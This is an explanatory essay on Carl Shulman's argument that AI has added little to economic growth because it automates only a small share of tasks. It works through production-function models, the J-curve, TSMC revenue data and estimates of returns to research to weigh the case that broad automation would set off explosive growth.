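# Carl Shulman on why AI has not yet produced economic growth

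## What did Shulman say in the 2023 interview about AI and economic growth?

Carl Shulman is a researcher who argues that artificial intelligence (AI) could make the world economy grow many times faster than it does today. In June 2023 he was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk and global health, and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Computers have improved enormously over several decades, but growth statistics have shown little sign of faster growth. Shulman's explanation is that machines that do only some of the work add little to total output, because people must still do the rest. He thinks machines that could do nearly all of the work would set off self-reinforcing growth.

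The popular short version of this explanation combines two interviews given a year apart. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, interviewed Shulman for seven or eight hours and released the conversation in two parts, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* on 14 June 2023 and *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* on 26 June 2023. The later interview is Rob Wiblin's for 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, from June 2024. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) Economic growth was a side topic in the 2023 interview, which was mostly about how AI might speed up its own development and whether AI systems might seize power from humans.

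### Output, productivity and production functions

Economists measure the size of an economy by its output. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the economist Anton Korinek defined output as the total value of the goods and services an economy produces. Gross domestic product (GDP) is that total for one country over a period, usually a year, and economic growth is the percentage rise in GDP after adjusting for inflation.

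*The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, defines explosive growth as growth in world GDP of 30% a year, against a historical average of about 3.5%. After ten years, an economy growing at 3.5% a year is about 41% bigger, while one growing at 30% is almost fourteen times its original size. Shulman used the term in 2023 without giving a figure, and adopted the 30% threshold in the 2024 interview.

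A production function is a formula that converts quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Hear This Idea (2021), another podcast, offered beginners a toy version:

Y = A × L × K / (L + K)

Here Y is output, L is labour, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and A is the level of technology. If A is 1 and the economy has 100 units each of labour and capital, output is 50. Doubling the capital alone raises output to about 67. Each further unit of capital adds less, and output can never pass 100 while labour stays at 100. Doubling labour and capital together doubles output.

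If A rises by 1%, output rises by 1% even with no extra workers or machines. Economists call this kind of growth total factor productivity growth. They calculate it by subtracting the contributions of added labour and capital from output growth, and treat the remainder as a rough measure of technical progress.

Labour and capital are complements in the toy formula, since each is worth more when the other is plentiful. Inputs are substitutes when more of one can make up for less of another, as with two brands of lorry. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, as in the toy formula, where it is one half, the scarce input limits output however abundant the others become. A bottleneck is an input or task that limits total output because nobody can expand it quickly.

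Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about where AI belongs in such a formula. Under partial automation, machines do some tasks but people must still do the others, so AI acts like extra capital and the size of the workforce still limits output. Under broad substitution for labour, AI and robots can do nearly all the tasks people are paid to do, at competitive cost, so they add to L as well as K and the size of the human workforce no longer limits output.

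### Weak tools and late returns

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Patel began by asking which feedback loops would start as AI approached human-level intelligence. In a feedback loop, the output of one round becomes the input for the next. Shulman described AI systems doing the research that improves AI. He expected software to improve first, because better software upgrades every chip already in use, whereas a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards. Physical industry, including robots that build more robots, would follow.

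Patel then said that programmers at OpenAI were reportedly already using Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so the loop was in some sense already running. He doubted that this amounted to much, and asked when AI's help would become significant. Shulman replied that the effect depends on how much AI helps. As an illustration, he said that Xerox's fax machines might raise the productivity of office work by 0.1% "or something". That would not produce explosive growth, because research at Xerox and its customers would become only 0.1% more effective.

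Shulman said the loop matters once AI contributes about as much as the human researchers do and raises their effective productivity by 50% or 100%. He used eight months as the time software improvements took to double the effective computing power available for AI. Cutting that to four months would bring the next improvement sooner, and the improved AI might then give a boost of 200%. The fax machine had no such effect because a gain of 0.1% would shorten eight months by only about six hours.

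Shulman thought AI could speed up AI research before it matched people at everything. Cheap systems could make up for their weaknesses through volume, for instance by writing and checking practice problems on a scale that no company would hire people for. He thought fully human-level AI would come "deep, deep" into this acceleration.

Shulman came closest to the question of missing growth about an hour later, when Patel suggested that an AI might contribute almost nothing until it was nearly as good as the best researchers. Shulman compared this to self-driving cars. A car with ten or a hundred times the human accident rate saves the driver's wage, but the cost of insuring it cancels the saving. He said that in many cases partial automation is not very usable, because an unreliable machine wastes the other resources around it. Patel pointed out that such unreliability would also keep AI from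 improving itself, and so prevent the loop from starting. "I mean this is why we're not there yet", Shulman answered. He was talking about AI research, and neither man connected the remark to GDP.

Shulman expected AI to get past the problem because the resources going into it were growing. The computing power used to train AI systems had grown about four times as fast since 2010 as it had over most of the field's earlier history. He acknowledged that the effort might fall short. Companies can shift a rapidly rising share of the world's money, chips and talent into AI only once, and if that shift ended without AGI, further progress would have to wait for ordinary growth in the economy and the population. He therefore thought advanced AI was much more likely to arrive in the ten years after 2023 than in any later decade of the century.

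Patel also put to him a version of the bottleneck argument about organisations, that the slowest part of a project sets the pace of the whole, so a lab would speed up little until AI could do every job in it. Shulman saw "a lot of truth" in this. Researchers at leading labs had told him that AI helped them little in their core speciality but saved them time on unfamiliar code and background questions, leaving more time for the work that was the bottleneck. He concluded that stronger bottlenecks would delay more of the economic and scientific returns until close to full AGI, while weaker ones would let intermediate systems produce good returns earlier.

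That conclusion turns a standard objection to fast growth into a prediction about its timing. If bottlenecks are strong, growth should look ordinary until late and then change quickly. But slow growth in the meantime does little to test the theory, since we would also expect it if AI never became economically important.

### Patel's three pieces of outside evidence

The main exchange about economists comes at 02:23:04 in the second part, under the heading "Markets & other evidence", and lasts about ten minutes. Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, observed that many people whom one would expect to have absorbed such a picture of the future had not done so. He named three sources of evidence from outside Shulman's own reasoning:

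- Interest rates. If markets expected either an enormous boom or a collapse, people would borrow against the future to spend now, and real interest rates would be higher.
- Forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting website, collects predictions about when AGI will arrive, and one can look at the median estimate.
- Economists. When someone asks them whether AGI could cause very rapid growth, they usually describe bottlenecks that would prevent the feedback loops from exploding.

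Patel assumed that all these people were miscalibrated and asked why. Shulman said some of the Metaculus dates for AGI were "shockingly soon", so the forecasters were close to his own view on timing. But they put the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent or less, while he put it at around 20%. Surveys of AI researchers gave AGI dates several decades later, although he noted that the answers shifted a good deal with the wording of the question.

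Shulman said that standard models of economic growth commonly predict explosive growth when given AI-related parameters. In his view, economists, even those who worked on AI, had largely not connected these models to measurements from the AI field, such as the rate at which software and chips improve. He named a report by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy as an attempt to do so. Shulman had said in the first part of the interview that the report grew out of his own earlier work and that he had advised on it, so it is not independent support for his view.

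In this answer, Shulman discussed the models but said almost nothing about the bottlenecks themselves. He did not say which ones economists had in mind or why they would stop limiting growth, and he discussed them at length only in 2024. The disagreement has continued since. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) still attributed the gap between the two camps largely to production bottlenecks.

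Shulman called his views contrarian and said that almost nobody was examining the problem through detailed models like his. He expected more people to adopt his views as AI advanced, and added that anyone who believes a claim, and believes that society will eventually see the answer, must expect others to come to agree. When Patel asked whether interest rates would rise in the coming years, Shulman said they would, to the extent that investors noticed what was happening. He accepted that his view contradicted the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information.

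Elsewhere in the second part, Shulman mentions growth only in passing. He says that a country left out of an industrial expansion would be helpless against one that had undergone it, that physical limits would end very fast growth fairly soon, and that he likes to answer talk of diminishing returns by asking for the ratio of output doublings to input doublings. He doesn't explain in any of these passages why AI had not yet raised growth.

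### Wiblin's question in 2024

Nobody asked Shulman in the 2023 interview why growth was not already rising. The episode notes for the second part list a discussion of why markets had not priced in explosive growth, but that concerns what investors expect, and an economy can fail to speed up for reasons unrelated to their expectations.

A year later, at 00:59:11 in the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked Shulman directly whether fifty years of flat or declining growth was in tension with his story. Wiblin said that if AGI were going to transform the economy in 2030 or 2040, growth should perhaps be increasing already, and should perhaps have been increasing for decades as information technology advanced. Shulman agreed that the point was important and answered that computers had so far been able to do only a small portion of the tasks in the economy.

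Most of the forecast comes from the 2023 interview, as do the remarks on weak tools and late returns. The explanation of past growth figures comes from 2024. Shulman did not present the combined argument as a list of premises. In the list, premises 1 and 2 give the explanation and premises 3 to 5 give the prediction, and a reader can accept the explanation without the prediction. The fourth premise slightly simplifies his view, because he expected the feedback loop in AI research to begin before machines could do nearly everything.

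1. Partial automation adds little to total output, because people must still do the remaining tasks.
2. AI today is partial automation.
3. Broad substitution for labour is achievable.
4. Broad substitution would start feedback loops, in which AI and robots produce better software, more chips and more robots, and these in turn produce the next round.
5. The feedback loops would outrun the bottlenecks for long enough to bring explosive growth.

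## Why has AI added so little to measured growth so far?

Shulman begins his answer to Wiblin with what happens when a population doubles. He expects output to double or more once investors have had time to build the extra houses, factories and tools. He gave the example of Japan, which has few natural resources per person but became very rich through its large population, advanced technology and economies of scale. Doubling the population raises output this much because it adds workers to every kind of work at once.

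Doubling the number of computers has added little to measured growth because computers have so far done only a small portion of the tasks in the economy. They took over arithmetic early, since humans are very bad at it. "Computer" was once a job title for people who calculated by hand, and machines now do the work of many millions of them for almost nothing. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman said that the world now uses billions of times as much of this arithmetic, but it is not worth billions of times the wages of the human computers. Extra calculations became less and less valuable because the other work they supported did not grow as much.

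Shulman estimated, without giving a source, that each doubling of the amount of computing has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by roughly one-fifth of a doubling, or about 15%. At that rate, a billionfold increase in computing (about thirty doublings) multiplies revenue by only about 64. He expects each doubling of computing to bring a full doubling of revenue or more as computers learn to do a larger share of tasks.

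He also argued that the world has had very little computing power compared with its brainpower. He assumed that an H100, an Nvidia chip costing tens of thousands of dollars, can do about as much computation as a human brain. Adding 10 million H100s in a year would then be like adding 10 million brains to a world of 8 billion, an increase of about 0.1%. Earlier computers were closer to the brain of an ant or a flukeworm, so he was not surprised that doubling their number did not double the economy.

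Wiblin asked what share of tasks machines could already do, and whether growth should have picked up if they could do half. Shulman did not estimate the share. He agreed that there had been too little computing power until recently, and said AI software had also used it inefficiently. In recent years, image recognition and language models had reached similar performance to earlier systems with a hundredth of the computation.

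Shulman cited both scarce computing power and AI's narrow range of tasks, which are separate explanations. If scarcity were the only problem, each brain-sized chip should already earn about as much as a skilled worker. The one-fifth figure suggests that the narrow range of tasks mattered more, at least in the past.

Poor reliability can further narrow the range of tasks that AI takes over from people. A driverless car, for example, saves no money if the extra insurance costs as much as the driver's wage. Shulman told Patel that this problem would shrink as AI became better at working independently and dealing with its own mistakes. Until then, AI can take over fewer tasks than demonstrations suggest.

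### A worked example

A small model shows how much partial automation can add. Suppose that output depends on a large number of equally important tasks, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, so that doing more of one task is a poor replacement for another. Output is then:

Y = 1 / (the average of 1/x across all tasks)

Here x is the amount of a given task that gets done. At the start x is 1 for every task, so output is 1. Machines then make a share a of the tasks free and unlimited. For those tasks 1/x falls to zero, while for the others it stays at 1. The average is therefore 1 − a, and output rises to:

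Y = 1 / (1 − a)

This assumes that workers stay in their old tasks even though machines now do them. If they move to the tasks that machines cannot do, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − a) times as many workers, which squares the gain. The table shows both cases, with the growth rate if the automation takes ten years.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if workers stay | Growth a year | Output if workers move | Growth a year |
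|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.1% | 1.23 | 2.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 7.2% | 4 | 15% |
| 99% | 100 | 58% | 10,000 | 151% |

The last row is unrealistic because the model leaves out land, energy and the time it takes to build machines. The first row is closer to Shulman's explanation of the past. Automating a tenth of all tasks adds at most 1% or 2% a year to output for a decade, even if machines can do an unlimited amount of those tasks.

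The model also reproduces his point about arithmetic. If machines do a tenth of the tasks ten times as much as before, output rises by about 10%. Doing those tasks a billion times as much raises it by about 11%, so almost all of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase.

However, the middle row limits what partial automation can explain. If machines had taken over half of all tasks within a decade, growth would have reached at least 7% a year, which would have been obvious. Shulman's explanation therefore works only if people have automated a small share of their tasks or have done so slowly. Automating half of all tasks over fifty years would add only about 1.4% a year if workers did not move to other tasks. In this way, computers could have contributed a good deal to ordinary growth without speeding it up.

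Real jobs also do not divide into tasks as neatly as they do in the model. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell repeated an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI. Suppose she has to write Trammell an email explaining a problem and then discuss it with him on a call. A language model might write the email faster, but she would have to study its wording before the call, so writing it herself is quicker. Someone counting automatable tasks would predict that her productivity doubles, but it does not change until AI can handle the call too.

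Trammell concluded that the gains from AI could come later and more suddenly than task-based models predict. This supports Shulman's view that bottlenecks delay the returns. It also means the share of tasks AI can do in isolation is a poor guide to how much growth it should have produced by now.

### Building AI and using AI

In 2025 the US economy grew by a little over 2% and the world economy by a little over 3%. These are ordinary rates, about a tenth of what counts as explosive growth.

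AI can raise GDP when companies build data centres, even if nobody finds a good use for them, and when workers and firms use AI to produce more. Shulman's explanation concerns the second effect. A construction boom shows that investors expect AI to be valuable, but the productivity gains have to come from use.

In 2025 the construction was large enough to matter for the whole US economy. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of the year, although it made up only about 4% of GDP. The 92% figure includes spending unrelated to AI and does not subtract imports.

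GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so spending on imports doesn't add to it. If an American company pays $100 for a server and $70 of that goes to foreign suppliers, US investment rises by $100 but US GDP by only $30. The other $70 is output in places such as Taiwan, home of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading maker of advanced chips. 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that TSMC's revenue reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 41% more in dollar terms than a year earlier.

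Construction also adds to growth only while spending on it is rising. If a country spends the same large sum on data centres every year, its GDP stays higher, but the spending adds to growth only in the first year.

Estimates of the gains from using AI are much smaller than Shulman's forecast. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in September 2026 that Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics, thought AI could raise productivity growth by 1.08 percentage points a year, provided that competition policy, education and labour-market institutions kept up. In the model above, an economy gains about that much by automating a tenth of its tasks over ten years. Aghion was estimating AI's potential, so his figure does not show that the gain has arrived.

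Trammell looked for signs of automation in the US national accounts. He followed a method from the economist William Nordhaus, who asked in a 2021 paper whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", a point at which growth accelerates without limit. If machines are replacing people throughout the economy, the owners of capital should receive a rising share of all income. Nordhaus found no such trend. Trammell updated the series, added some similar ones and found them all as flat. He compared relying on these economy-wide measures to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window, and warned that they could lag badly, especially if AI transformed software long before it reached the rest of the economy.

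He then traced spending on particular goods back through their supply chains to see how much went to capital and how much to labour. If a good's whole price went to capital, it could in principle keep being produced without people. For semiconductors the split had always been about half and half, although the data appear only every five years. Trammell thought this measure could give earlier warning than the economy-wide ones, because fully automated chip production might then drive the automation of other goods. Both kinds of measure suggest that broad substitution for labour had not begun, as Shulman's explanation requires.

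### Other explanations for the missing growth

Economists faced a similar puzzle with computers. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation now known as the Solow paradox. US productivity growth did rise in the mid-1990s, stayed high for about a decade and then fell back.

One reading of that episode is that firms needed years to learn how to use computers. Shulman's account also fits the episode. Computers took over a limited set of tasks, and then the gains ran out.

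Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed the idea of slow adoption in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). They argued that a major new technology requires investments that are mostly left out of national accounts, such as retraining staff and reorganising firms. Suppose a firm assigns ten of its 100 workers to reorganise it around AI. Its sales fall by about a tenth while its wage bill stays the same, so its measured productivity drops, although the firm is building something valuable. Later the reorganisation raises sales, and measured productivity rises too much because the earlier investment was left out. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

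After counting the hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than the official figures showed.

The J-curve and partial automation are hard to tell apart because both predict weak figures now and better ones later. If slow adoption is the problem, growth should rise as firms reorganise, even if AI stops improving, and the firms that reorganised first should pull far ahead of the rest. Under partial automation, even well-organised firms' gains should level off until AI can take over more of their tasks. Both explanations could be true, since a firm may be slow to adopt tools that would help it only a little.

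AI may also have already created a lot of value that GDP does not record. Trammell argued for taking this possibility seriously by imagining an economy that produces only horses. Its real GDP doubles whenever the number of horses doubles, and this can continue forever. Yet no number of horses would give its people what a middle-class American can buy today. A single number for real output therefore cannot fully capture the value of inventing new goods.

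The way statisticians combine goods also holds down measured growth. Real GDP growth is the average growth of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. A new service that makes up 0.1% of GDP and doubles in a year therefore adds only 0.1 percentage points to growth. New goods start with a tiny share because few people can afford them. Their share rises as they become cheaper, then falls once people have nearly as much as they want, as has happened with food. Trammell thought this could keep measured growth fairly low for a while even after full automation, though he doubted that growth would stay near today's rate indefinitely.

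Trammell was describing a possible future, and his own data give some reason to doubt that mismeasurement hides much automation today. The share of income going to capital does not depend on how statisticians value new goods, so it should have risen if machines had already replaced workers on a large scale without this showing up in GDP.

### Testing the explanation early

Shulman's explanation can be tested before AI replaces almost all human work, because he mentioned several things that should change sooner. He told Patel that investors' expectations would show up first in the valuations of AI companies and chip makers, and only later in interest rates. In the 2010s he had helped to identify companies that would benefit from an AI boom, including TSMC and Nvidia, and such a portfolio had since done better than the market. But valuations reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong.

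He also made a prediction about TSMC that we can now check. On TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), held on 20 July, chief executive C. C. Wei said that processors for AI servers brought in about 6% of revenue. He forecast growth of close to 50% a year for five years, which would take the share to the "low teens". Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, took this to mean by 2027. Shulman cited the forecast in the 80,000 Hours interview and said he expected the share to be higher. (He could not have said this to Patel, whose interview came out the month before TSMC's call.)

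His forecast came true early. TSMC (2026) reported in January that it had spent $40.9 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI, had made up a high-teens percentage of that year's revenue. The comparison with 2023 is approximate, because that year's figure also included ordinary processors doing AI work. On the same call, TSMC forecast that its total revenue would grow by close to 30% in 2026, and that its AI accelerator revenue would grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage a year from 2024 to 2029. If AI accelerator revenue grew at that rate in 2026, it would exceed a fifth of the total.

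Later results show the same pattern. 郑 reported that high-performance computing, a broader category that includes AI chips, rose from 44% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2023 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026. Total revenue roughly tripled over that period, so TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing grew more than fourfold.

This is good evidence that Shulman understood the demand for AI chips better than their main manufacturer did, but weaker evidence for his explanation of slow growth. TSMC's sales depend on how much its customers want to build, so they would be the same even if the data centres later proved unprofitable.

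A better test is how much of a doubling in revenue accompanies each doubling of computing, provided the revenue comes from people and firms using computers rather than from companies stocking up on chips. When the world's computing triples in a year, the industry's revenue should rise by about 25% if the old fraction of one-fifth still holds, or triple if the fraction has reached one. A steady rise from one-fifth towards one would support Shulman's view that computers are becoming useful for more kinds of work, and it should be visible well before they can do everything. If the fraction stayed near one-fifth while AI became far more capable, that would be evidence against his view.

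Price changes complicate this test. When chips are scarce, suppliers can charge more, which raises revenue without making computers more useful. TSMC (2026) reported a gross margin of 67.7% for the second quarter of 2026, up from 54.1% three years earlier. It attributed the latest quarterly increase mainly to lower costs and fuller factories, but the three-year increase shows that revenue can rise faster than the cost of making chips. Competition among AI companies can instead lower prices, so that customers receive more of the benefits and revenue understates them.

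The worked example suggests that if surveys of working time showed machines had taken over half of people's former tasks within about ten years, growth should by then have reached several per cent a year. If growth were still 2% or 3%, slow adoption could not be the reason, because the machines would already be doing the work. Either the remaining tasks would be much harder to substitute for than the example assumes, or GDP would be missing most of what the machines produced.

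## Why would growth speed up once AI can do most work?

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman said AI would speed up growth by greatly increasing the amount of research, so technology would improve faster. He said the number of human workers would also stop limiting physical industry, because the number of machines that can do their jobs can grow along with the number of factories.

### Software, then chips, then robots

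Shulman expects three feedback loops, which he orders by how much new equipment each needs. Software comes first because it needs none. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this loop, in which better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI.

Better chips would come next. Nvidia designs its chips and sends the files to TSMC, which makes them. Shulman told Patel that if AI did the work of a million chip designers, compared with Nvidia's 10,000 or more, it would soon find most of the gains possible with TSMC's existing processes. The first new chips would still take a few months to arrive. Even if chip technology stopped improving, manufacturers could keep making the same design for years, spreading its development cost over far more chips. He guessed this might cut the cost of computing by another factor of ten,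 after which electricity would be the main expense.

Robots come last because there are so few of them. Manufacturers make only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, but more than 60 million cars. Shulman estimated that car factories, if converted, could produce machinery weighing about as much as a billion human-sized robots each year. In the meantime, people would do the physical work. A worker wearing a headset could follow instructions from an AI that knew every step of the job. Eventually robots would do more physical work than people and would build the next factories themselves.

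### How fast research gets harder

The software and chip loops both depend on research, and each improvement to a technology usually takes more work than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found the same tendency in every area they examined.

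Shulman draws a more optimistic lesson from their chip data. He said the computing power a dollar buys had risen about a millionfold over the period, which is about 20 doublings. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of research effort brought nearly five doublings of computing power per dollar. This ratio is called the returns to research. If computers could do the research themselves, a millionfold increase in computing would supply far more than 18 times as many researchers.

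The ratio is slightly lower when progress is measured by chip density, as in the paper, instead of computing per dollar. Patel quoted growth of 35% a year in density and 7% a year in researchers. At those rates, researchers increase 18-fold in about 43 years while density rises about 400,000-fold, which gives a ratio of about 4.4. Shulman put the ratio at four to five and thought it had since fallen a little as chips neared their physical limits.

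Chips are also an unusually favourable case. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate of only 0.32, from the same paper, for productivity in the whole US economy. At that value, doubling research effort raises productivity by about a quarter.

### The software loop in numbers

Shulman estimated that each doubling of software efficiency takes 25% to 35% more effort than the one before. At 30%, the returns to research are about 2.6.

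Suppose AI systems do all the research and the first doubling takes eight months. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling needs 1.3 times as much work, so the larger workforce finishes it in 0.65 times the time, or 5.2 months. The doublings after that take 3.4 and 2.2 months, and the whole endless series adds up to a finite time:

8 + 8 × 0.65 + 8 × 0.65² + … = 8 / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 23 months

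The first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about 22.5 months, and the tenth takes five days.

Shulman did not expect this to continue indefinitely. He spoke of doubling times falling to four months, then two, then one, until software approached the best the available hardware could run. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that progress can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per loop shrinks towards zero. Developing and testing a new AI system always takes some time, which rules this out. But progress could still be fast. Even if no doubling could take less than a month, software could improve about 4,000-fold a year.

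The calculation also assumes that AI does all the research, that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful work, and that there is always enough computing power for their experiments. The table shows what happens when some of the numbers change.

| Case | Extra effort each doubling needs | Extra effort available | Doubling times in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman's estimate | 30% | 100% | 8, 5.2, 3.4, 2.2 |
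| Shulman's estimate, but computing for experiments is fixed | 30% | 41% | 8, 7.4, 6.8, 6.2 |
| Returns of 1 | 100% | 100% | 8, 8, 8, 8 |
| Returns of 0.8 | 138% | 100% | 8, 9.5, 11.3, 13.5 |

The second row assumes that researchers and computing matter equally, so doubling the researchers alone raises research effort by only 41%. Progress still accelerates, but the series now adds up to more than eight years. Duplicated work among the AI researchers would have a similar effect. If returns fall below one, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

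The last row shows why a machine able to design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" cause one.

### Recent estimates for AI software

Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to AI software research at about one, well below the 2.6 implied by Shulman's estimate. They assume the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls by two-thirds each year. Efficiency therefore triples each year, about as fast as research effort has been growing.

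Part of the difference comes from what each side counts. Shulman looked mainly at the number of researchers, which he thought had been doubling only every several years. Leading AI companies have since doubled or tripled their staff each year. Cunningham and colleagues also count the computing used for experiments, which has grown about as fast. They cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, leaving 10% for the final training of its models.

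Their figure is rough. They also list estimates of the yearly gain in software efficiency that range from 1.5-fold, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold, for the whole development process. With the same growth in effort, those estimates would give returns of about 0.4 and 2.1, one below the threshold and one above it. Effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would mean lower returns. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had risen 100-fold in six months.

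AI also does not yet do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. That is about 60% of the gain needed, although the effect has been getting stronger.

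In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for making more chips. The software loop can start soonest, but on these estimates it is the least likely of the three to sustain acceleration.

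Faster progress in AI software would not necessarily speed up the economy either. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets much better at improving algorithms but not at most other paid work. This could happen because a computer can quickly check whether an algorithm runs faster, while checking whether someone has managed a hospital well is much harder.

### Labour that factories can make

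The other half of Shulman's argument does not need rapid invention. A standard production function is:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

As before, Y is output, A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. The number α measures how strongly output depends on capital and is usually around 0.3. At that value, if the workforce stays the same, doubling capital raises output by only 23%, and ten doublings raise it about eightfold.

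Now suppose that firms can build AI workers and robots, and that they build m of them for every unit of other capital. Human workers soon become a negligible part of the total, so L = mK and:

Y = A · K^α · (mK)^(1−α) = A · m^(1−α) · K

Everything that multiplies capital (K) is constant, so output is proportional to capital. Ten doublings of capital now raise output about a thousandfold, even if technology never improves.

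How fast this economy grows depends on how much it reinvests and how soon its machines pay for themselves. If s is the share of output reinvested, T the payback time in years and d the share of machines that wear out each year, the growth rate is roughly:

g = s/T − d

If the economy reinvests half its output and a tenth of its machines wear out each year, it grows by about 7% a year when machines take three years to pay for themselves, and by about 40% when they take one year. Growth reaches 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, if machines pay for themselves within 15 months, or within six months if the economy reinvests only a fifth of its output. Shulman expects high returns to encourage saving, because far more people would give up spending now for a return of 100% than for a return of 2%.

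### Payback times for chips and robots

By Shulman's figures, an AI chip could pay for itself in less than two weeks of continuous work. An H100 chip cost about $30,000 when he spoke to Wiblin. If it could do work worth $100 an hour, it would earn that back in 300 hours.

That price is based on a chip factory operating for many years. To double within a year, the industry would have to build new factories and recover their cost almost at once. Shulman noted that TSMC had about $70 billion of revenue in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment. To pay for all of that plant and equipment out of one year's sales, TSMC would have to charge roughly two and a half times as much. Even if the full price of an H100 rose in the same proportion, the chip would pay for itself in about a month.

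The $100 an hour could not last, however, because the price of the chips' work would fall as their number grew, just as the value of arithmetic fell. Shulman told Patel that the financial and physical returns would diverge, and that what mattered was the physical work the machines did and how long they took to reproduce themselves.

The argument is weaker for robots. Shulman started with an industrial robot costing $50,000 and a factory worker earning $50,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night as well as the best workers might produce a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of output a year, which would repay its cost in a few months. But he thought building factories for a single year's production could raise capital costs tenfold. He expected mass production, better designs and the removal of human labour costs to offset this increase. The number of robots could then double in less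 than a year, and later within months.

The growth rate depends heavily on those savings. If a robot's cost rose to $500,000 and it produced $200,000 a year, it would pay for itself in two and a half years. If half of output were reinvested and a tenth of machines wore out each year, the economy would grow by about 10% a year, which is several times today's rate but not explosive. Shulman accepted that someone who thought robot and solar technology were already near their limits could argue for a doubling time of two or even four years, which would mean growth of about 41% or 19% a year.

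Energy supply has to grow too. In sunny places, the best solar panels produce the energy used to make them in about two-thirds of a year. Building the panel factories quickly would lengthen that time, but Shulman thought that about another tenfold improvement in the technology could bring the doubling time down to a month. He pointed out that the price of solar panels had fallen from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1.

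### What the growth models find

In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would greatly raise the growth rate across a wide range of assumptions. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough on its own, and by their account it matters less than automating production.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had reached a more conditional result in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, automating research can raise growth or even make it accelerate without limit, but growth can stay modest even after nearly complete automation if a few essential tasks are hard to improve.

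In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson explained why AI might revive an older pattern of growth. For most of history, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas and raised output again. This loop weakened around 1900, when richer societies began having fewer children. If AI can replace labour, higher output can again produce more workers. Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. His 2023 report, which Shulman recommended to Patel, modelled the transition itself and let readers enter their own estimates of software progress and returns to research.

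Erdil and Besiroglu turn the older pattern into a condition. Suppose that machines do all the work and that doubling them raises output by b doublings. If research spending doubles at the same time, technology adds r more doublings, where r is the returns to research. Growth keeps accelerating if:

b + r > 1

With r at 0.32, growth would accelerate if b exceeded 0.68, meaning that doubling all the machines raised output by more than about 60%. The economy as a whole can therefore accelerate even with returns below one, which would stop the software loop from accelerating by itself.

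Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy with no technical progress, where growth comes only from building AI workers. From estimates of the brain's computing power and the price of chips, they calculate that an AI equal to an average American worker would cost about $15,000, assuming its software was as efficient as the brain. Growth would then exceed 30% a year if the economy saved about 20% of its output, a normal rate for a Western country. If each AI worker cost $50,000 instead, the economy would have to save about 46% for the same growth. After reviewing the arguments against explosive growth, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

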